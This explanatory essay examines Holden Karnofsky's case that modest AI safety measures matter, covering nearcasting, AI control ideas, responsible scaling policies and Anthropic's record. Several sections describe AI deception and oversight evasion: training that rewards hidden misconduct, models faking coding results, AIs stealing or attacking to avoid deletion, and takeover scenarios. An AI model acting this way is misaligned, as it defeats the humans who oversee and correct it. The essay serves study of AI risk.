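# Holden Karnofsky's "success without dignity" and the value of modest safety measures

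## What was Karnofsky arguing against, and what is nearcasting?

"Success without dignity" is Holden Karnofsky's name for the view that humanity has a real chance of keeping control of the world even if it handles the arrival of powerful AI badly. He argued for this view in a March 2023 essay. The name is a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written a year earlier that humanity was all but certain to fail and should try to die with dignity. Karnofsky's view implies that modest, imperfect safety measures, the sort a company in a hurry might accept, deserve a lot of effort. On Yudkowsky's view, such measures barely change the chance of survival, and only something far more demanding would change it much.

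Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends where to donate, and then Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. Since 2025 he has worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In 2023, before he joined, he disclosed that his wife is Anthropic's co-founder and president and owns significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He wrote that this might affect his views, though he did not think readers could safely infer particular opinions from it. The disclosure is most relevant to his argument that a careful company at the front of the field does good.

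### Misalignment and takeover

Companies build their leading AI models in two main stages. In pretraining, a model predicts each next fragment of an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the predictions would have been slightly better. The model learns language and a great many human concepts this way. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a human or another AI judges the results, and the algorithm shifts the weights toward whatever the judge approved. No one writes the model's aims into it at either stage. Developers can see that the model performs well, but they mostly can't tell from the weights how or why.

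An AI is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers did not intend. In Karnofsky's main account, this could happen because of mistakes by the judge who scores the AI's answers in training. A judge who is confused about a question will mark down a true answer and reward a false one, and a judge who cannot spot faked data will reward it. Training reinforces whatever behaviour the judge approves, which sometimes includes deception. Power and resources are useful for almost any goal, so a habit of acquiring them could score well across many tasks. Karnofsky compares this to evolution, which favoured humans who had more offspring but produced a species that pursues status and pleasure and invented birth control.

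AI takeover means AI systems gaining control of the world against human wishes. Karnofsky leaves open whether they would kill people or only keep them out of the way. He argues that AIs no smarter than humans could take over, a case published in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (January 2023), he says other people's estimates of the likelihood of takeover range from roughly 1% to 99%, and he calls his own argument for concern far from conclusive.

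### Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity"

Yudkowsky was near the top of that range. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had worked on alignment, the problem of building AI that does what its developers intend, for longer than almost anyone. On 1 April 2022 he announced on the forum LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy, "Death With Dignity". His pessimism was serious. According to a clarification he endorsed, the April Fool's joke was limited to the title and a closing exchange in which he lets a nervous reader believe the whole post is a joke.

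He concedes that MIRI has not solved alignment, and he sees nobody else about to. He imagines that researchers who study the insides of AI models become good enough to warn that a new model may be planning to deceive its operators. Management asks what to do, but the researchers have no answer, because detecting such a plan doesn't tell them how to build a model that would not form one. The project goes ahead because the warning is uncertain and rivals are close behind. He also thinks restraint at the most cautious companies would not help much. If DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, he expects that Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

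When survival is that unlikely, Yudkowsky writes, doubling the chance takes it "from 0% to 0%", which gives people little motivation. So he proposes that they measure their progress in dignity, which he defines by humanity's log-odds of survival. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In base 2, every doubling of the odds adds one bit. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to about 0.2% therefore earns one bit of dignity, and so does raising it from 50% to 67%, although the second gain is more than 150 times as large in plain probability. Yudkowsky thinks humanity is stuck near the flat bottom of the "logistic success curve", the S-shaped curve of success against effort, and log-odds let people there see that their work still counts.

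This is less resigned than it sounds. Someone who maximises log-odds of survival also maximises the chance of survival, and Yudkowsky dismisses the idea that dignity means accepting death. He wants people to stop assuming that a favourite scheme will work on the grounds that everyone dies otherwise. People who reason this way usually do it more than once, and three such assumptions, each with a one-in-five chance of being true, leave them planning for a world that has less than one chance in a hundred of existing. He would rather people plan for the world they expect, so that someone is ready to take advantage if his picture turns out to be wrong in some helpful way.

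Yudkowsky says little in the post about why alignment should be this hard. He mostly takes the difficulty as known and likens the field to rocket prototyping and computer security, where surprises usually make things worse. Readers who doubt that premise will find advice on how to behave in a hopeless situation but little proof that the situation is hopeless. MIRI did act on the premise, reporting in its 2024 communications strategy that it had shifted its priorities from technical alignment research to policy, communications and technical governance, to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

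### Planning for AI that arrives soon

Karnofsky's concern about the debate was that many actions that would help under one theory of how AI arrives would do harm under another. Slowing the leaders down makes sense if the main danger is that everyone rushes, but it may be the worst thing to do if the main danger is that the wrong people develop AI first. He saw little prospect of settling such questions as long as people argued about a technology that might be decades away.

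In *AI strategy nearcasting*, Karnofsky (2022) proposed nearcasting, which means answering strategic questions about transformative AI on the assumption that it arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. Transformative AI here means AI powerful enough to change the world drastically, for example by automating most of the work in science and technology. One version of the assumption adds that companies build it soon, with the methods they already use. He took the term from nowcasting. For example, the website FiveThirtyEight estimated who would win an election if it were held today, which is easier than predicting the real result months ahead.

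Karnofsky thought nearcasting was worthwhile for several reasons. Working out what to do if transformative AI came tomorrow gives planners a starting point, from which they can ask how the real future is likely to differ. If AI does come soon, people will have the least time to react, so advance thinking is most useful in that case. People can also repeat the exercise every year or two and see how the conclusions change. Karnofsky did not consider this a good feedback loop, but strategy for transformative AI offers hardly any others.

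Karnofsky acknowledges nearcasting's main weakness, which is that people may be bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and he expects any nearcast to look silly in some respects afterwards. His defence is that some features of the future are easier to foresee than others, much as one can predict decades of rising temperatures without knowing whether it will rain on a given day three weeks from now. That is fair, but the analyst still has to judge which features are predictable. One commenter on LessWrong also objected to the name, because nowcasting has a track record and nearcasting does not.

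### Magma's choice

The nearcast centers on an imaginary company called Magma, which Karnofsky took from an analysis by his colleague Ajeya Cotra. Magma's leaders have good reason to think they can build transformative AI within a year by training a model on a wide range of tasks with human feedback. The economy has not yet taken off, and nobody can say much about what goes on inside a model. Karnofsky also assumes that Magma can hold a system back for 6 to 24 months for safety without a competitor releasing something similar and less safe in the meantime. He admits that a world this ordinary so close to transformative AI implies a more abrupt transition than he expects. He chose this scenario because a single company facing one large decision is easier to think about than dozens of companies making small ones.

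Magma faces a risk whether or not it builds a powerful AI system. If it trains and deploys one, the system may turn out to be misaligned and take over, which Karnofsky calls action risk. If it doesn't, a less careful developer may build one instead, which is inaction risk. The first piece on Magma's options dealt with the technical question of how the company might use its spare months to judge its models' work more accurately, set some AIs to check others, and test hard for dangerous behaviour. Two researchers extended the scenario, with Karnofsky's comments on their draft. One estimated Magma's chance of avoiding an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 25%, the other at 56%. Both were considering the same careful company with the same head start, so the difference gives some idea of how much a nearcast leaves uncertain.

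Even if Magma succeeds in building a safe system of roughly human ability, other developers can still deploy dangerous ones. Karnofsky calls stopping them the deployment problem. For this problem he added a second imaginary actor, IAIA, an international AI agency named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. It might be anything from a private nonprofit to a treaty-backed body. Its job is to track AI projects and to censure dangerous ones or shut them down.

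The analysis then follows the two actors through three periods. Before anyone has AI that is both powerful and safe, Magma works on alignment, guards its weights against theft, and seeks deals with rivals, including mergers, that would ease the race. IAIA monitors the other companies and spreads safety techniques. Once Magma has safe and powerful systems, it uses them to find security holes, improve alignment methods, watch for misaligned AI elsewhere, and compete with that AI for money and influence. The hope is that a modest lead for careful developers grows into a large one. But a few dangerous systems might be able to do catastrophic damage even when safe ones far outnumber them. In that case, IAIA may have to urge governments to suppress dangerous projects by threats, cyberattack or military force. In the last period, misaligned AI is no longer a serious threat, and the concern becomes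 how people and governments will use aligned AI.

In a shorter version for general readers, Karnofsky compared the problem to a race through a minefield in which one mine can kill every runner. Even if making a powerful system safe took only about 10% more effort than making a dangerous one, he wrote, he would find the situation nerve-wracking, because so many developers might skip the extra work. He did not expect the market to correct this. Customers will pay for a system that behaves well as far as anyone can tell, and building one may take much less work, and different work, than building one that is safe when it has a chance to seize power.

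### A failure story and two successes

*How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* tells a story about how the gap between seeming safe and being safe could lead to disaster. It opens with customer-service chatbots that give out false information or insult people. Companies train them to do this less often, and some observers conclude that the market takes care of safety. Later systems do much of the research on AI, and companies begin to give them open-ended goals such as finding a profitable trading strategy. The incidents then get worse, with one AI inventing data to make its new algorithm look good and others breaking into bank accounts to make money.

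The companies respond as before by training against each behaviour they catch, and incidents fall. But this training penalises only the misconduct people discover, so it also favours systems that are better at predicting what people will discover. It replaces the habit of stealing whenever possible with one of stealing only when the theft will never come to light, and one way to ensure that is to permanently remove humans' ability to punish it. Good behaviour and well-hidden bad behaviour then look alike from outside, which Karnofsky calls the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who doped for years while appearing clean. He also describes a King Lear problem, which is that no test conducted while humans hold power can show how a system will act once they have given it up.

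In the middle of the story, two employees argue. One points to a chart showing that incidents are falling. The other replies that the chart would look the same if the AIs were simply getting more patient, and asks for a slower schedule, government regulation, security good enough to stop foreign spies, or at least a bigger budget for speculative safety research. The answer each time is that competitors will not wait, and deployment continues. Stronger warnings follow, including a bank robbery that AIs on both sides of the security system appear to have arranged. But by the time investigators understand one incident, developers have replaced the AI behind it with a better one. In the end, AIs run companies, then countries, and humans no longer decide anything important.

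Karnofsky offers this scenario as something to visualise and does not claim that the details will come true. It is compelling because the people in it are ordinary. They test their products, fix the faults they find, and have reasons for every decision. He adds that if earlier research had produced the right tools, the worried employee could have asked the company merely to "add some relatively cheap bells and whistles" to its training and run a few extra tests. The company might have agreed to a request that small despite the argument about competitors.

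He wrote two success stories to contrast with the failure, one in which AI advances fairly gradually and one in which the jump is more sudden. Both depend on a leading AI company and a standards-and-monitoring organisation making a long run of good decisions. The company has to be ahead, use its lead to work on safety, and recognise when its systems are not yet fit to release, while the standards body has to restrain everyone else. Karnofsky could not count on either. In March 2023 he set these stories aside and imagined a future of "minimal dignity", in which the communities and research fields concerned with misaligned AI hardly grow and produce no surprising insights, and he asked whether humanity might avoid a takeover anyway.

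## How could humanity avoid AI takeover while handling AI badly?

In his March 2023 essay, Karnofsky put the chance of avoiding takeover in a minimal-dignity future at more than 10%. Takeover could still be much more likely than not, and the essay leaves aside most other ways AI could go wrong. But 10% is well above the flat bottom of the success curve, where Yudkowsky had placed humanity, and Karnofsky thought extra effort was worth most when events could go either way.

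Karnofsky felt he owed little argument for the claim that humanity could handle AI badly and still avoid takeover. Takeover is a fairly specific event, and the minimal-dignity conditions are compatible with many other outcomes, so he thought anyone certain of takeover should give the reasons. He also had an intuition that most successful human ventures look like "dumpster fires" from close up, and gave as examples the eradication of smallpox, recent progress in solar power, and the absence of any nuclear detonation outside tests since 1945. Safety measures with many flaws may likewise still help prevent takeover.

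One commenter on LessWrong agreed that the burden of proof lay with the pessimists but thought history offered some support for their view. The commenter argued that people who introduce a revolutionary technology have almost never shown much foresight about its long-term effects. Social media companies made little effort to prevent the harm they might do to society, and the food industry did little about obesity. The commenter concluded that humanity has never had much control over technological progress, so a good outcome would take a radical change for the better. Karnofsky later answered a similar worry by saying that the industrial revolution hurt many people without ending civilisation. The commenter's examples fit that answer, since societies survived them too.

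The commenter also doubted that anyone could get far by arguing from priors, and that seems right. Karnofsky's default is a good reply to someone who is certain of doom, but someone who thinks takeover is 95% likely can accept that default and still disagree about the 10%. To support the 10% figure, Karnofsky needed to describe how things might go well. He did so, while granting that many readers would find his description vague and wishful.

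### Getting to safe AI of roughly human ability

Karnofsky's scenario started with the initial alignment problem, which is building the first AI systems that are both safe and "human-level-ish." He used that term for systems that roughly match human abilities overall, with different strengths and weaknesses, and do not greatly exceed them. He supposed that a company trains such a system in the usual two stages. He thought danger was likely by default but not assured, and that it depended on four things nobody could predict well.

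How accurately the judges score the AI's work matters because their mistakes can reward deception. But companies have commercial reasons to want accurate scores. They might split hard tasks into pieces that people can check, or have AIs argue over whether an answer is right, and Karnofsky could imagine moderate spending on such methods helping a lot.

Much also depends on what high scores teach a model. It might learn to do what its supervisor wants, or it might learn to make the supervisor believe it did well. Pretraining on human writing probably gives it both ideas. Karnofsky hoped that basic audits would make it hard for an AI of merely human ability to fool people, so that training would favour the honest policy. A fairly small amount of reinforcement learning might then be enough to teach it that policy.

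Supervisors can also choose between letting an AI take a long series of unchecked steps and rewarding it if they like the result, and approving each step as it comes. Rewarding results leaves a lot of room to reinforce deception by mistake. Approving steps may still teach the AI to do what people think they want, which can differ from what they really want, but Karnofsky considered this noticeably less dangerous. Unfortunately, training on results looks more powerful, and he expected the strongest systems to use a good deal of it.

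The remaining unknown is whether a sufficiently capable AI tends to become a maximiser, an agent that pursues some ambitious goal as far as it can. In a dialogue with Karnofsky, Nate Soares of MIRI argued that capable AI would have to be a maximiser. Karnofsky thought the question was open and saw nothing in current training methods clearly set up to produce maximisers.

He then described some countermeasures that needed luck but no breakthrough. Developers could train AI watchdogs to make the strongest case they can that another AI is dangerous. People would examine a random sample of these arguments in depth, and developers would reward the watchdogs for important, correct arguments and penalise them for spurious ones. Developers could also red-team a system, which means looking for situations in which it misbehaves and training the misbehaviour out. They might also find a way to train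 a model on its own internal states, for instance by penalising whatever happens inside it when it is dishonest.

Each of these measures gets weaker as AI gets stronger. People will struggle to judge a debate between AIs much cleverer than they are. A more capable model is better at noticing when it is being tested, and if developers train a model on its internal states, it may learn to disguise them. Karnofsky conceded all of this and claimed only that the measures might work for human-level-ish systems. Even for those systems, red-teaming looks a lot like what the companies do in his own failure story, where training against every fault people catch favours faults they cannot catch.

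### The growth of reinforcement learning

In 2023 Karnofsky took some comfort in the fact that companies trained their best models mostly by pretraining, with "tiny amounts of reinforcement learning". This gave the models few chances to learn that deception works. He could even imagine developers reaching transformative AI by scaling up such models and giving them a longer memory and the ability to delegate work to copies, though he guessed that training methods would become more dangerous.

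When Rob Wiblin interviewed Karnofsky again in July 2025 for 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, both took it for granted that reinforcement learning had become a large part of training. Karnofsky said he had expected this and had, if anything, worried about it too much. He had pictured companies telling an AI to make money by any means, leaving it alone for a long time and rewarding it according to the profit. Instead, companies were mostly training AI on short tasks with easily checked results, especially in coding, and making more progress this way than he would have guessed.

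He compared this with evolution, which selected humans for how many offspring they had over a whole lifetime. That left them years to accumulate power, with nobody watching for bad behaviour, and they ended up fairly power-seeking. Training an AI on coding tasks is more like a software engineer's career. An engineer may learn to cheat a little and play office politics, but doesn't usually end up wanting to rule the world.

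Karnofsky's evidence in 2025 was mixed. Models cheated on coding tasks by disguising failures as successes, apparently knowingly. This is the inaccurate reinforcement he had worried about in 2023. But researchers looking for AIs that tried to gain money or set up copies of themselves had found little. He doubted that the models were hiding such behavior, because they were still too unreliable to conceal it. He therefore distinguishes AI that is only misaligned, which he thinks already exists, from misaligned AI that also seeks power.

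The comforting premise of 2023 has been replaced by a narrower one, that reinforcement learning on short, well-defined tasks does not make AIs ambitious. Karnofsky expected the tasks to get longer, perhaps lasting days, and said he was not confident about where training would go. He hoped companies would automate their own research before they started training AIs to pursue open-ended goals, and would then have a large team of AIs working out how to do that training safely.

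### What safe AI could do about dangerous AI

Even if the initial alignment problem is solved, the deployment problem remains, because others can still build dangerous AI. In the Magma scenario, a careful company and a capable agency deal with this. In a minimal-dignity future, neither is likely to do its job well, and Karnofsky relies instead on the enormous amount of work AIs could do. In the 2025 interview, he suggested that a few months with many fast human-level-ish AIs could yield thousands or even millions of person-years of research.

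The same AIs could also speed up research on more dangerous systems. Karnofsky is hopeful because one decisive result might be enough, so safety research does not have to keep up for long. The AIs might find an alignment method that is cheap, keeps working as systems become more capable, and spreads widely. They might demonstrate the danger so convincingly, and help make the case so well, that governments impose standards and monitoring. Some other development might also be enough, such as AIs becoming so good at finding and patching security holes that cyber defence overtakes attack and people can contain even extremely capable systems.

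Any of these could make misaligned AI rare compared with aligned AI. Humans and aligned AIs could then use their greater numbers to suppress misaligned AI, making it rarer still. By 2025 Karnofsky had added to this list technology that lets rivals verify each other's promises without trusting each other, and software that detects dangerous AI behaviour much as an antivirus program detects malware.

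The demonstration of danger fits poorly with the essay's premise. In a footnote, Karnofsky says that interpretability research might lead to a monitoring regime by showing that AI is dangerous, but that such a regime would be much more dignified than the future he imagines. Presumably he can appeal to one here because AIs would do much of the research and persuasion that would otherwise require a larger human community, though governments would still have to act on what the AIs showed them.

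### How long would the human-level period last?

The most obvious objection is that there may not be enough time for all of this. AI could advance so quickly that its supervisors have to align superhuman systems, which is harder, before they have aligned human-level-ish ones to help. Karnofsky called this plausible but saw no reason to put its probability above 50%. He did expect very fast progress by historical standards. He noted that an analysis by the researcher Tom Davidson implied there could be only months between human-level-ish AI and something far more capable, but said that months might be enough for a lot of work.

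Karnofsky thought the form of the growth mattered a great deal. If AIs improve hardware and software mainly so that companies can run more copies, the number of roughly human-level AI workers grows explosively, but the countermeasures above could still work. They start to fail if each AI becomes much more capable. He thought this more dangerous path was somewhat more likely, though he found it hard to say.

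The closest thing to a measurement of the pace is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI. METR's staff spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate. They tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and they saw no obvious bottleneck in the coming year. The twofold estimate is shaky, because it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

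Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR and took no part in the assessment, calculated that a doubling of overall progress implies a far larger speed-up for researchers. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts from the premise that a model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. Good ideas also run out sooner at the higher speed, which raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up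 at about twelve times.

If the acceleration feeds on itself, Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI will become so good at AI research in 2027 that a company would rather lose its entire human research staff than the AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028, so the two milestones could be less than a year apart.

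Davidson (2026) is more cautious in *Updates from METR report*. He treats the findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. The doubling happened without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against the most extreme view of computing power as a bottleneck. A shortage of compute for experiments could still cap progress at several times today's pace, and he calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

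AI that speeds up research could strengthen or weaken Karnofsky's argument. If it multiplied safety researchers' labour by ten, they could do five years of work in six months. But this helps only if companies use the extra labour for safety, and a company that is handling AI badly will probably use most of it to make AI more capable. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, but according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion.

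### Could a few misaligned AIs defeat many aligned ones?

Another objection is that catastrophe could follow even if aligned AIs greatly outnumber misaligned ones. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) that well-behaved AIs would often fail to stop dangerous ones of similar generality. Attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust the good AIs enough to let them act, and the defenders may lack resources. He concludes that preventing disaster may require extreme steps, such as forcibly stopping anyone from building AGI.

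Karnofsky replied that history shows little sign of this imbalance. Capable people who want to cause mass destruction even at their own expense occasionally appear, but the worst of them did their damage by building a following or taking over a government rather than by acting alone. He added that even a small number of human survivors, backed by far more numerous aligned AIs, might stop the misaligned ones. Misaligned AIs would also be less likely to attack if they expected to lose.

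That last point is weak. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an AI expecting its developers to delete it may prefer a small chance of winning to certain defeat, and that other AIs may attack because they overestimate their chances. The same post adds that such attacks would probably come early, from systems no stronger than humanity. That would at least give people a warning.

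In 2025 Karnofsky compared aligned AIs with the police, who work under far more constraints than criminals and still mostly keep order. If the most successful companies take moderate precautions and their AIs run most of the economy, he expects those AIs to detect and sabotage the dangerous ones. But he said there is a problem if the irresponsible companies are not behind. Wiblin pressed him on biological weapons, on countries that hand military power to AI because they fear falling behind, and on races in which recklessness is an advantage. Karnofsky accepted that these could break the pattern but did not think they should be the default expectation. His historical examples also all involve humans against humans, so they are weaker evidence about attackers who can invent new weapons.

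### Adding up the objections

Karnofsky lists a third objection, that capable AI must be power-seeking, and gives each of the three a less than 50% chance of being right. It could still be likely that at least one is right. If each has a 40% chance and they are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. At 49% each, it is about 87%.

The objections are probably not independent. Someone who learned that capable AI must be power-seeking would also have reason to fear a few rogue systems more. If all three objections were right or wrong together, the chance that none was right would be 60%. Takeover also wouldn't be certain if one of them were right. Fast progress, for example, would matter less if alignment turned out to be easy. Even if any correct objection did make takeover certain, and the chance that none was right were only 22%, humanity would need only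 about an even chance in the remaining cases for Karnofsky's figure of more than 10% to hold narrowly, despite his own doubts.

### "Less Dignity, More Hope"

About six months before the July 2025 interview, Karnofsky privately circulated an update titled "Less Dignity, More Hope". Humanity's handling of AI had clearly worsened since 2023, when leading scientists and company heads signed a statement on extinction risk from AI and Britain held an international summit. In the interview, he said moderate attempts at regulation had since met "incredible hostility", and there had been an attempt to bar American states from regulating AI, with no federal rules to replace theirs. The chatbot Grok had called itself MechaHitler with little apparent consequence for its maker. He rated humanity's handling of AI as probably close to 0 on a scale of 0 to 10.

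Karnofsky's hope came mostly from the technology. In older accounts, AI went from the level of a slow-witted human to Einstein's and beyond almost at once. Karnofsky thought AI had passed the lower level around GPT-4 in 2023, and that researchers had since spent two and a half years with systems clever enough to be worth studying but not clever enough to take over. He also imagined being an AI that wanted to seize power, and thought his cause would seem pretty hopeless if three other AIs were watching him and someone was probing his brain even somewhat effectively. He allowed that a strong enough superintelligence could get around all that, but thought it would have to be far above human level, and that people could get a lot of useful work out of AI before then.

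80,000 Hours summarises Karnofsky's odds of a good outcome, if humanity stays reckless, as roughly 50/50. In the interview he was slightly more hopeful, saying that things would probably end well even if people "do a horrible job with this". Both views are considerably more optimistic than his 10% floor of 2023, although a good outcome involves more than avoiding takeover. Much of his new optimism came from AI's slow progress through the range of human ability, but METR's estimate suggests that the pace had roughly doubled by the following autumn.

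## Which modest measures did he propose, and have AI companies kept to them?

Karnofsky's *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, published in June 2023, set out what people could do to improve the odds of avoiding AI takeover. He called it a playbook rather than a plan because a plan suits a goal like starting a company, which won't happen by default and requires several particular things to go right. He thought humanity might avoid takeover by default, so people could try a number of plays and do more of whatever worked. He favoured measures where partial success helps somewhat and greater success helps more, even if people neglect everything else.

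There were four of them: alignment research, information security, a successful but careful AI company, and standards and monitoring.

### Alignment research and information security

If aligning the first human-level-ish AIs turns out to be fairly easy, a small amount of research, for instance on scoring AIs' work more accurately, might determine whether it succeeds. Karnofsky also hoped for even one hard-won observation of a model that seemed to stop misbehaving after training but was still checking each situation for a chance to misbehave in secret. Researchers would discover this by looking inside the model, and such a case would help persuade governments. Unfinished research would be useful too, because safe AIs could later continue it and do far more.

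The big win would be a method that works on systems far more capable than humans and has a low safety tax, meaning that a developer gives up little money, time or performance to use it. Karnofsky thought this unlikely to come soon. As in his March essay, he considered the arguments that alignment is too hard for modest progress to matter plausible but probably wrong.

Information security matters because a company's caution does little good if a foreign state steals its model's weights. Karnofsky thought a handful of very good security people could make such a theft difficult and unreliable. Some people considered the task hopeless, but he replied that making a theft take months still delays the thieves by months, and that they would also have to reproduce much of the software and working practice around the model. The only large success he could picture was a somewhat far-fetched one, an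 environment secure enough to hold misaligned AIs more capable than humans.

He later qualified this in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post from February 2026. He took responsibility for emphasising the protection of model weights and said he now better understood how hard it is to protect them against the strongest attackers. He worried that this emphasis had led Anthropic to neglect duller security work.

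### A careful company

Karnofsky, whose wife is Anthropic's president, called helping AI companies the trickiest item on his list and the one with the greatest potential for harm. A company that is reasonably competitive and unusually worried about alignment could earn money to fund safety research, develop practices that others copy, and give safety-minded people experience that they take elsewhere. If it had a lead of several months, it could use its AIs to work on alignment before anyone else had comparable systems.

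But an AI company can also do almost unlimited harm, and its leaders can always argue that they must move fast and raise money now to do good later. Karnofsky knew no failsafe way to tell which leaders to trust, but he thought people could still get this roughly right. He also thought that staying out would achieve little, because most people building AI did not worry about existential risk and would not slow down in response.

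He also assumed that such a company need not speed up the field much, as long as it released nothing more advanced than its rivals had. That assumption has not held up well. In July 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that many people thought Anthropic had the best models in the world. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead speeds up the field, though he thinks it also gives a company more power to move others towards good practice.

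### A "squishy" standard

For standards and monitoring, Karnofsky imagined a rule for AI that could survive on its own. If an AI seemed able to copy itself thousands of times, get tens of millions of dollars to keep the copies running, and withstand a few companies' attempts to shut it down, its developer could not deploy it or train anything much larger without strong assurances. Outside experts would try to break into the company's systems, and the company would publish its reasons for believing the AI was aligned and take public comments.

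All of this would be voluntary and, in his word, "squishy". A company could choose a lenient auditor or violate the spirit of the rules, and if it abandoned the standard, it would only have to disclose this. Karnofsky still expected it to help, because releasing a model that nobody could show to be safe would risk bad publicity and unhappy staff, which would give leaders a reason to demand progress on alignment. In the best case, governments that decided to regulate AI would hire people from the companies and auditors already doing this work and copy their frameworks. The United States might then enforce the rules abroad, with sanctions or cyberattacks if necessary.

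He accepted that companies could game any such standard, but noted that gameable rules still change behaviour. He gave more weight to the risk that a standard would slow careful companies and let careless ones overtake them. He replied that careless companies might struggle to attract talent and customers.

Carl Shulman, a researcher whose ideas Karnofsky drew on heavily, pointed out a limit of partial compliance in a comment that Karnofsky printed in a footnote. Campaigns against nuclear power and genetically modified crops cut their adoption by more than half, and the countries that kept using them did not take over the world's industry or food supply. But effective compute in AI (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) was growing at least fourfold a year, so a defector with a sixteenth of the leaders' resources could reach the same level of danger within two years. A rule that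 most companies obey therefore delays the danger by some months. Shulman thought the delay could be valuable, but only if someone used it to find a longer-lasting solution.

### Why would a company in a hurry agree?

Karnofsky emphasizes measures that burden companies little because of how he sees the race. In the 2025 interview, he said he thought several companies did not believe in the risks and would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out. He rejected the view, held by many people concerned about AI, that every company would like to slow down and fears only that the others won't. Companies that don't believe in the risks will not adopt a measure that makes them lose their place in the race, but they might adopt one that burdens them very little.

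Karnofsky compared making safety measures cheap to developing solar power, where public money funded years of research until the product could compete on its own merits. Similarly, a safety-minded company can spend heavily to get a technique working, and others can then adopt it at little cost. Safety work also offsets some of its own cost by attracting better staff, who give a company more slack. Karnofsky said many of Anthropic's best people had joined because they wanted to work on safety.

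Amodei describes using recruitment to put pressure on rivals. When a candidate joins because of some responsible practice, he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account of his company's influence, and he names no practice that spread this way. But companies do copy each other's practices. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first.

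### The cage-free comparison

Karnofsky had seen corporate pressure work in farm animal welfare. When Open Philanthropy took an interest in the field, activists were protesting with fake blood, handing out leaflets promoting veganism, and probably hoping for an eventual ban on factory farming. Open Philanthropy hired Lewis Bollard, who thought advocates would do better to approach companies directly. Advocates asked grocers and fast-food chains to pledge to sell only cage-free eggs. Ten protesters would turn up, and the company would make the pledge to avoid the publicity. After the first few companies agreed, others followed quickly.

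Karnofsky put the share of pledges kept at "like 50%, maybe more". He considered this Open Philanthropy's most successful programme, and concluded that advocates have to be content with making a situation better when they cannot make it good. He did not think companies alone could reduce AI risk to a low level. He thought that would take government policy, but that companies were much easier to influence.

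He called the two cases similar but not identical, and they differ in important ways. A company that keeps its egg pledge helps hens whatever its competitors do, but a company that ignores an AI standard can endanger everyone. It is therefore less useful for half the AI companies to keep their pledges, unless they can restrain the rest. Anyone who visits a barn can see whether it has cages, while tests of an AI's dangerous abilities are often inconclusive. The cage-free advocates also knew what they wanted companies to do, whereas Karnofsky says a huge amount of work remains in finding cheap measures for AI. And keeping an AI pledge became much more expensive every year, which is not true of producing cage-free eggs.

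### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 Karnofsky worked with METR to turn the vague standard into something companies might agree to. They called it a responsible scaling policy, under which a company voluntarily ties its safeguards to the dangerous capabilities its models reach. He hoped it would push companies to improve their safeguards, give regulators something to build on, and help people agree about the risks. He says getting companies to pause voluntarily was never a core goal.

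Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It defined ascending AI Safety Levels, each with safeguards a model would need once it became capable enough. According to the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models advanced faster than its safety procedures. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

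Anthropic's policy always had an exception, which later became broader. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor racing towards imminent global catastrophe. The October 2024 version let it loosen them if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, although Anthropic would then have to make the case for government action.

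Anthropic's record of revisions also includes smaller adjustments. In 2024 the company admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. That year it also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first activated the third level of safeguards, it amended a footnote so that the level's security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

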